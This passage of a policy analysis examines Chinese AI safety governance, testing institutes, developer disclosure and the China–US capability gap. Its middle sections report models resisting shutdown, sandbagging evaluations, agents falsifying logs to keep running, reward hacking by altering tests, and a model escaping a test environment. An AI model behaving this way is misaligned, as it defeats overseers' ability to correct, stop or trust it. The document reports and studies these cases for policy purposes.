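Leaders have also begun to sound more worried. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said a month later that AI must always remain under human control. In September the country's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten the party's hold on power. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026) that the spy chief's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If the party believes AI could end its rule, it has a strong reason to listen to warnings.

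Whether the advice caused the change is much less clear. The speaker on ChinaTalk attributed the change largely to the technology's progress, which leaders could follow without advisers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that many of the intense academic debates had little influence on policy. Officials may also interpret advice differently from the scientists who give it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

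Private advice probably works best for general dangers that senior experts already understand. A professor can tell a minister that advanced models might help attackers break into power stations, because the evidence is in published research. But the professor may not know about a failed test at a company last week. That information has to come from an engineer, through managers who may prefer not to pass it on. Officials can demand information from companies, but they have to know what to ask for.

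During the Wuhan outbreak, local officials had early information through official channels, but the public did not learn for three weeks that the virus was spreading between people. When only officials know about a danger, the public can neither tell whether they are acting on it nor press them to act faster.

Open debate can also fail to produce action. After the September warnings, President Trump called the idea of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" and rejected calls to slow down, so in the short term the American campaign failed to persuade the person who mattered most. Its supporters could still appeal to other politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI, members of Congress used the warning to demand new limits, according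 to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A Chinese adviser whom Xi had turned down could try again in private, but could not safely take the case to the public or to a rival politician.

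## Safety rules, testing and disclosure at Chinese developers

Regulators can make a company look for dangers even when its staff and the public cannot make it do so. Chinese regulators already require public chatbots to pass tests for forbidden content. They have done much less about frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control.

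### Whether content tests crowd out other safety work

The compulsory tests mostly concern content security, which means preventing illegal or politically unacceptable output. A company must pass them before launching a chatbot, but it doesn't have to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A start-up with ten people working on safety and a release planned for next month will probably do the compulsory work first and may never get to other safety work.

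Some of that work is useful for other kinds of safety. To pass, a company has to test its model and teach it to refuse some requests without refusing similar but harmless ones. An engineer who can train a model to distinguish history questions about 1989 from calls to protest could use the same methods to train it to distinguish chemistry homework from requests for help making nerve gas.

These skills are less useful for finding out what a model can do. A refusal test only checks whether the finished chatbot declines a bad request. To test for dangerous capabilities, researchers try to get around the refusals, give the model tools such as a command line, and see whether it can complete a harmful task over many steps. A model might refuse 97% of requests for attack code and still be able to break into a server once someone trains the refusals away. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model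 can try to remove its refusals, so capability tests are especially important for Chinese developers.

In August 2026 ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department reportedly grew out of a data team, and its known tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. That work affects what a model learns about dangerous subjects, but none of it tests for dangerous capabilities, so the department is weak evidence that the company is paying more attention to frontier risk.

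Chinese developers do not publish how they divide their safety staff between political content and frontier risk, so nobody has directly measured how far work on political content displaces work on frontier risk. The evidence comes from regulatory requirements, test results and company disclosures.

### Loss of control in the national frameworks

TC260, the committee that wrote the content tests, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Each edition lists the risks of AI and recommends ways to reduce them. The first edition already covered frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted. The committee could not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, The Straits Times reported.

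The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden jump in AI's intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said on the CAC's website that the main goal had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reported cases in which models modified or disabled the script meant to shut them down. In other reported cases, models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result. The framework also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people might not be able to predict or control where this leads.

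The 2026 edition focuses particularly on agents. An appendix recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. The South Korean news site OhmyNews compares these controls to personnel management.

Four months earlier, on 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had issued a separate policy on agents. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first.

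These documents cover both the dangers that worry Western safety researchers and those that worry the party. OhmyNews points out that the 2026 framework also includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". TC260 classes foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. For this reason, Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects to a remark by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Americans do. It argues that much of what Chinese tests measure is agreement with the party's definition of safety.

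That is a fair description of the compulsory tests, but the passages on deception and shutdown have no obvious political use and could have come from an American laboratory's report. It is harder to judge whether national leaders share the concern. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* found it unclear from Xi's July 2026 speech whether China's leaders worry about flaws in a model's goals, as the international safety community does, or about control in some broader sense.

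### Which rules bind developers

None of the three frameworks is legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use the latest one as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it may win customers' trust. The Carnegie Endowment sees the frameworks as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations.

| Document | Date | What developers must or should do | Status |
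|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | 2023 | Pass content tests and let regulators inspect training data | Binding on public services |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | 2025 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Binding |
| AI ethics review measures | April 2026 | Have a committee review projects before they proceed | Binding |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Policy document |
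| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guard against deception, resistance to shutdown and other risks | Guidance |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Not yet published | Planned as mandatory |

The policy on agents is the hardest of these to classify. Press reports describe it as a set of requirements, but a legal commentary on Mondaq calls it a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. Companies would be unwise to ignore it, because the CAC also decides whether they can launch their chatbots.

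The Interim Measures exempt models that a company keeps for its own research, however capable they are. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can inspect how a developer trained the model behind a public chatbot. But no current rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a model during training.

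The ethics review measures may cover some research that the Interim Measures exempt. The ethics measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that assess AI projects in advance, and some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the industry ministry and nine other bodies removed that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The effect will depend on details that standards bodies were still working out, such as how to assess a project's risks. A company's committee may also be reluctant to stop the company's most important project.

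In an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China does not currently require frontier models to undergo regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhang said regulation relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Courts can give companies another reason to be careful. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, writes that a September 2026 ruling by the Supreme People's Court allows people to hold the makers and sellers of AI systems liable for injuries and property damage. Liability deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth.

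Several scholars want a general AI law. In an essay described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development of extremely dangerous systems. In April 2026, articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe for a single law. In August, a Chinese diplomat said the government was speeding up its research on AI legislation.

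### The state's main testing institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the most regular public testing. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes mostly anonymous results. The programme is voluntary and separate from the CAC's compulsory content tests.

CAICT has several times changed what it tests. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. In early 2025 it published results only on hallucination, the tendency to invent facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. It tested coding models that July, so the programme had not shrunk to hallucination alone.

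The coding tests covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the fifteen as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the output could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to trick them. The results reflect badly on companies the government celebrates, which suggests that a state institute can publish bad news about Chinese AI. But CAICT didn't disclose which model received which rating, so a bank choosing a coding model can't tell which two are high risk.

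In November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It judged that the harm could be very severe but was unlikely in the near future. It also observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values. This observation is some of the best evidence that political priorities have shaped safety testing, because it comes from an institution that does the testing.

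In an earlier test of DeepSeek's R1, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the model's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and labelled this a new type of content security risk. Researchers worried about loss of control would instead have examined the same text for signs that the model was planning to deceive someone.

CAICT then widened its programme with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026. The benchmark covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only some of these areas. In early results, agents that run on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that content training does not automatically make agents safe.

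Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another official described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

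### Concordia AI and the research laboratories

Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, tests models for frontier risk and publishes the results on a monitoring platform. In May it said its first report of 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may account for some of the increase.

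The May result fits the idea that experience with content tests helps with some dangers more than others. A company that knows how to train refusals can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but refusal training offers less protection when the request is innocent and the model carries it out in a harmful way. Other explanations are possible, including that loss of control is a harder problem for every developer.

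State-backed laboratories do much of the other technical work. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory released results from its own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory also helped build PACEbench, which measures whether models can break into realistic computer networks. None of the seven models tested on PACEbench in 2025 got past real defences such as a web application firewall, but models have become much better at hacking since then.

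Some Chinese researchers have published evidence of harmful behavior by AI agents. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. An agent that predicted it might be shut down would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate.

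Censorship has evidently not stopped Chinese scientists from studying frontier risk. Concordia AI has collected more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025. The 2024 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* reported that testers were looking beyond toxicity, bias and content security and giving more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. Concordia AI found less Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

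These researchers also have a growing role in writing standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at its first meeting. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. Concordia joined soon afterwards. The committee that wrote the political tests is gaining people who understand other dangers, which is the best evidence that content regulation can build capacity for frontier safety. But the main testers work for or alongside the state, so they have reasons to avoid embarrassing it.

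### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Companies look weaker than researchers in the most detailed international comparison. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven specialists graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their scores. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who has warned of human extinction.

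| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | No |
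| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, a category that includes harmful output, privacy and watermarks on AI-made images. They were only one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta. Both got an F on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. This is the pattern to expect if regulation has led companies to control output but given them little reason to look for frontier risks. The institute's reviewers similarly attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the country's regulations, and criticised leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

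DeepSeek operates under the same rules but got only a D- for current harms, so rules alone evidently do not produce consistent results. Its overall grade had also fallen from a D the previous winter.

Some companies may have received lower grades because they did not answer the institute's survey. It asked about outside testing, internal use of new models and safety teams, subjects on which companies publish little, and returning it was one of the indicators. The five companies that answered had the five highest scores. But more careful companies may be more willing to answer, and Alibaba scored 0.87 out of 4.3 without answering, almost the same as Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88. The institute's evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so it leaves out some later Chinese safety measures.

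As with the whistleblowing scores, the political system alone can't explain the poor grades, since xAI and Mistral failed too. But all three Chinese companies scored below four of the six others. None of the three has published a safety framework, a document that states which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish one. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of these companies had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

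The leading American companies' frameworks are also weaker than they look. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Still, outsiders can notice when a company breaks a promise it made publicly.

### What open weights reveal

Safety results are scarce even for models that anyone can download. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

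The percentage is a crude measure because it counts a small early model the same as a leading one, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies. SemiAnalysis's more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major releases. Chinese companies may run such tests privately.

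| What outsiders can see | Leading Chinese developers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best models | Often public | Private |
| Company safety framework | None from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek | Published |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No full set for a leading text model | Published for some major models |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | None known | At Anthropic and OpenAI |

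Open weights are a form of disclosure because researchers can remove a model's refusals, without asking the developer, to see what a malicious user could do with it. In August 2026, for instance, British government researchers reported that a Chinese model had evaded the limits of their test environment.

Chinese developers also describe some failures in their technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found accounts of agents that crashed a company's internal systems (*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). Many cases involve reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly, as when a coding agent changes the tests instead of fixing the program. In an unusually frank statement in June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking an inevitable result of training a model hard on an imperfect goal.

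Published weights do not show which safety tests a developer ran or who decided that the model was safe to release. Outsiders can examine the model only after its weights are published, when the developer can no longer recall it. TC260 says in its 2026 framework that outsiders find it hard to check the safeguards of closed models, but that users can strip the safeguards from open ones and the developer can't repair every copy.

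American companies have begun to give some outside evaluators earlier access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees', and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Both companies can remove some confidential information from the published reports, and no federal law requires these arrangements. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but officials have not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

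### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 but held back the weights at first, a compromise between open and closed release. The model was nearly as good at hacking as the best American models and had found flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

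Delaying the open weights gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can run the model privately. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, so the delay helps only if people use the time to fix their software.

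Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Two scholars at Tongji University nevertheless argue that China lacks a proper way to assess open models and track where they spread. They propose a permanent centre that would sort models by capability and by how much harm attackers could do with them.

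### Reports that go to the government

When an AI system causes a serious cybersecurity incident, China's 2025 reporting measures require the organisation involved to inform the authorities, but not the public. A developer whose agent attacked another company could therefore comply with the measures without telling its customers. TC260's guidelines on classifying and responding to AI incidents do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

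The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to tell the public either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving their agents in 2026. Colville found no comparable disclosure in Chinese developers' technical papers, none of which described an agent causing an incident in another organisation's systems. Outsiders cannot tell whether no such incident had happened or companies had reported it only to officials.

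Private reporting can still improve safety if officials investigate and warn other developers. It can also protect people, since publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers. But that does not explain why Z.ai removed a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified from its website, because the company had claimed that all of them were already public. Z.ai said that it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

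## Whether political control helps or handicaps China in the competition

According to estimates published in 2026, the best Chinese models are two to nine months behind the best American ones. Political control should explain part of that gap if it seriously handicaps Chinese developers, but if it helps them, some other disadvantage must outweigh the help.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka put it 93 days behind the best closed models, counting back from 3 December to when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score. Raschka kept to an early version of the index because the company often changes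 the tests.

When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the lag was only 64 days. Neither model changed over the next month, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made just before a major Chinese release will show a longer lag than one made just after it.

The gap can look different when measured by scores instead of dates, and its size depends partly on the version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47 on the current version (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). At the start of September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found the best open model only three points behind the leader (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). American companies then released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis also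 added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model invents facts. K3.1 Pro's score is 28% below Fable 5.2's on the current version but only 8% below on the version Raschka used.

Estimates of how far a model lags behind the leading ones can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. Three estimates for DeepSeek's V4 differ by a factor of almost four. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used nine tests of cybersecurity, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

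| Source | What it measured | DeepSeek V4's lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

Two of CAISI's tests used questions that developers had not seen. That probably matters, because a model can score well on a published test if the questions were in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Some of the difference may be because the private tests cover different skills.

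In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap with the frontier in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Its May estimate for general ability was four months. A Chinese model can be close to the frontier in everyday programming but further behind in hacking.

All of these figures compare released models, and most compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 private.

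### What forecasters expected in 2023

A gap of a few months is much smaller than some people expected when the CAC published its first draft rules for chatbots. Stephen Roach, an economist at Yale, argued in the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* that large language models depend on information, so censorship would leave China with "small language models". He also expected that the harder the CAC tried to control chatbots, the less they would be able to produce.

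Roach admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely, but cited ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. It gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom from limits on online content, compared with an average of 20 across 70 countries. In June 2023, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, was also sceptical of China's position.

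ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), by the journalist Wenhao Ma, reports that observers had considered censorship almost certain to hold back Chinese models such as Ernie Bot. Early products seemed to support that view, but a rushed launch explains Ernie Bot's weak debut at least as well. Baidu launched the model in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and the company's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that it was "not perfect" and that the market had demanded a quick release.

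By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 also has at least 2 trillion parameters, so China did not end up with literally small models either. RAND made a better forecast in June 2025, when it expected China to remain at least a close second.

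Roach was right that censorship would restrict what chatbots said about politics, but mistakenly treated Chinese text as the main ingredient of a capable model. Qian pointed out in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that Chinese and American laboratories pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Pretraining has also become a smaller part of the work. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it would fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training would rise from 5% to 55%. Chinese companies may divide their computing power differently, but they too can use post-training to improve their models' mathematics and coding without political text.

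### Chips, money and American models

Chinese developers have other disadvantages that are easier to measure than censorship, the largest of which is computing power. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to an essay by Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs. This lead lets American companies train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

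Domestic chips do not yet make up the difference. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second when running a trained model at low numerical precision, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei could compensate by connecting many more chips, but it would have to manufacture them, power them and write software to coordinate them.

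Many Chinese companies instead rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, particularly in South-east Asia. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, The Straits Times reported. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expected the rule to put acute short-term pressure on the training of large models. Companies that build applications were much less affected, because few train their own models.

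Funding is a related problem. Most large laboratories depend on investors or a parent company to pay for training before customers do, and revenue helps attract that investment. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert thinks the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability. Graylin and colleagues found that text chatbots earn little inside China, so Chinese laboratories increasingly rely on foreign customers for growth.

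Chinese developers may also depend on American models. Many people in the industry believe Chinese companies have made large gains by distilling them, although several Chinese laboratories deny it. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against the practice. American companies also hide much of their models' written reasoning, which would otherwise be useful training material. Tom's Hardware says the gap could grow to nine months if these defences work, but gives no calculation.

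### What a widening gap would prove

One way to separate the effects of censorship and chip shortages is to compare Chinese developers' lag before and after only one of them changes. Suppose censorship delays developers by one month and a chip shortage delays them by two, so they trail by three months. If Washington then tightens its chip rules, censorship stays the same, and the lag grows to six months, the chip rules are the more likely cause of the increase.

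Censorship would still account for one of the six months. The observations would be the same if it had accounted for none of the gap all along, or for two of the original three months. A comparison like this can help explain why a gap grew, but it cannot measure an effect that stayed constant. To measure that, researchers would need to see censorship change while the supply of chips stayed steady.

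Events in late 2026 fit this example less well than they might seem to. The gap may not have widened. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro only 64. The new licence rule also came too late to explain the December scores, because Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro by early November, before Washington announced the rule. The rule's effects should appear in later models. Z.ai has reportedly postponed some releases because it has less access to advanced chips, which may be an early sign.

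The longer record also suggests that chips are not the whole explanation. On yaroslavvb's measure, the gap shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026, although American export controls and Chinese censorship were both in force throughout. Chinese developers were evidently able to gain ground despite both handicaps, and rented chips, better training methods and distillation may all have helped.

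American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as chip access changed, so either change could explain a wider gap in 2027. Chinese political control has also varied. The Carnegie Endowment found that it loosens and tightens with leaders' confidence in Chinese technology, and in 2026 the government added travel approvals and proposed new export controls.

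Politics also affects China's access to chips. Beijing has stopped companies from buying some American chips that they could have bought legally. Washington's controls are also partly a response to how China is governed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, wants tighter export controls to help keep democracies ahead of autocracies. A democratic China might have found it easier to buy Nvidia chips, though the United States could still have restricted sales to a military rival. Some of the harm from the chip shortage may therefore be an indirect result of China's political system.

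A comparison over a few months would also miss slow damage. If researchers choose safer projects or decide not to return from abroad, Chinese models could be worse years later. Even so, a sevenfold difference in computing power explains most of today's gap better than any measured effect of censorship does. Nobody has shown that refusal training or content tests have held back a leading developer to a comparable degree.

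### The handicap case

Guo and Xu argue that China cannot lead an industrial revolution based on AI, partly because of censorship and bureaucracies that do not share information, and partly because of its economy. They blame China's system of economic governance for a vicious cycle of weak demand, excess production and falling prices. On this view, Chinese companies could build excellent models and still find too few customers at home who can pay for them, so the case that political control is a handicap does not depend on today's benchmark scores.

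Graylin and colleagues found that text chatbots earn little in China, which supports this, but weak demand has causes besides authoritarian rule, including the collapse of the property market. Weak demand can also encourage companies to adopt AI. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* notes that firms with poor sales find AI attractive because it cuts costs.

An article in East Asia Forum, an Australian policy journal, calls political control a "stability tax" on Chinese AI, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). China leads in batteries, solar panels and electric cars, which work equally well under any government. But a language model is valuable because people can ask it about anything, which the Communist Party wants to limit. China could therefore excel at manufacturing and still be at a disadvantage in generative AI.

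As evidence, the article reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts about politically sensitive topics. Pan and Xu measured a refusal rate of about 36% for DeepSeek, so the rate depends heavily on the questions and on what researchers count as a refusal. Either rate would be a serious defect in a model for journalists or historians.

The article makes a convincing case that censorship handicaps Chinese models, but it doesn't reliably measure by how much. Most programmers never ask a model about Tiananmen, and Chinese models refused fewer than one in a thousand of Spörer's questions about company reports. The handicap is probably large for news, education and political research and very small for programming. Kimi K3's success in coding is consistent with this.

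### Foreign trust and lost sales

Chinese companies could lose sales because of distrust even where censorship has no effect on the answers. A bank may never ask about Taiwan but still worry that a Chinese supplier would hand over the bank's data or have to withdraw a product. Foreign customers matter more to Chinese laboratories because the laboratories earn so little at home.

IANS reports that Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. These bans show distrust of a Chinese company, but not that censorship caused the distrust. A government worried about where its employees' data goes would probably ban the app even if it discussed the Communist Party freely. Jürgen Seitz, a German professor who favours using Chinese models, recommends running them on European servers, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. That would protect the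 data but leave any political bias in the weights. Lingua Sinica adds that developers who built on Chinese models had difficulty removing this bias.

East Asia Forum also cites estimates that people downloaded DeepSeek's app 171 million times in 2025 and 35 million times between January and June 2026. IANS repeats the estimates without naming who made them. If downloads continued at the same rate, the total for 2026 would be 70 million, about 59% lower than in 2025.

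Even a fall of that size is weak evidence of lost trust. R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and new apps often attract a burst of curious users. People who keep an app don't need to download it again, and others may have switched to Kimi or Qwen. Data on how many people outside China still use DeepSeek, and why others stopped, would be much more informative.

Developers have become more willing to use Chinese models. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese. These users had American alternatives, so censorship evidently did not deter them.

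But high usage has not brought in much money. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The usage figures are from a year later, and low prices explain some of the gap between usage and revenue. If a Chinese model cost a sixth as much as an American one and people used both equally, the Chinese model would receive 14% of the revenue. Large companies also tend to buy directly from American developers or through American cloud services, where Chinese models are much less common.

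Beijing could damage trust further by restricting exports. The rules it proposed in October 2026 would let companies keep releasing open models, but they worried foreign start-ups and universities that depended on those models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop the flow of models if it wanted to. Customers who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, but they cannot count on getting the next version.

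American suppliers have a similar problem. Washington briefly stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in 2026, which increased European fears of depending on the United States. Seitz used the episode to argue for Chinese open models as a temporary alternative. Distrust of China is a commercial handicap, but its size depends partly on how much foreign customers trust the United States.

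### The advantage case

People who see political control as an advantage usually cite deployment first. Mint reports that the government's "AI Plus" programme aims for new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can press state hospitals, schools and factories to adopt AI without waiting for each one to decide. Even if American models stay slightly better, China could gain more from AI by using it more widely.

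China, however, has often been slow to spread new technology through its economy, so a target doesn't show that adoption has happened. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points to limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. A local official can buy an AI system for every hospital in a city, but doctors will use it only if it works with their records and saves them time.

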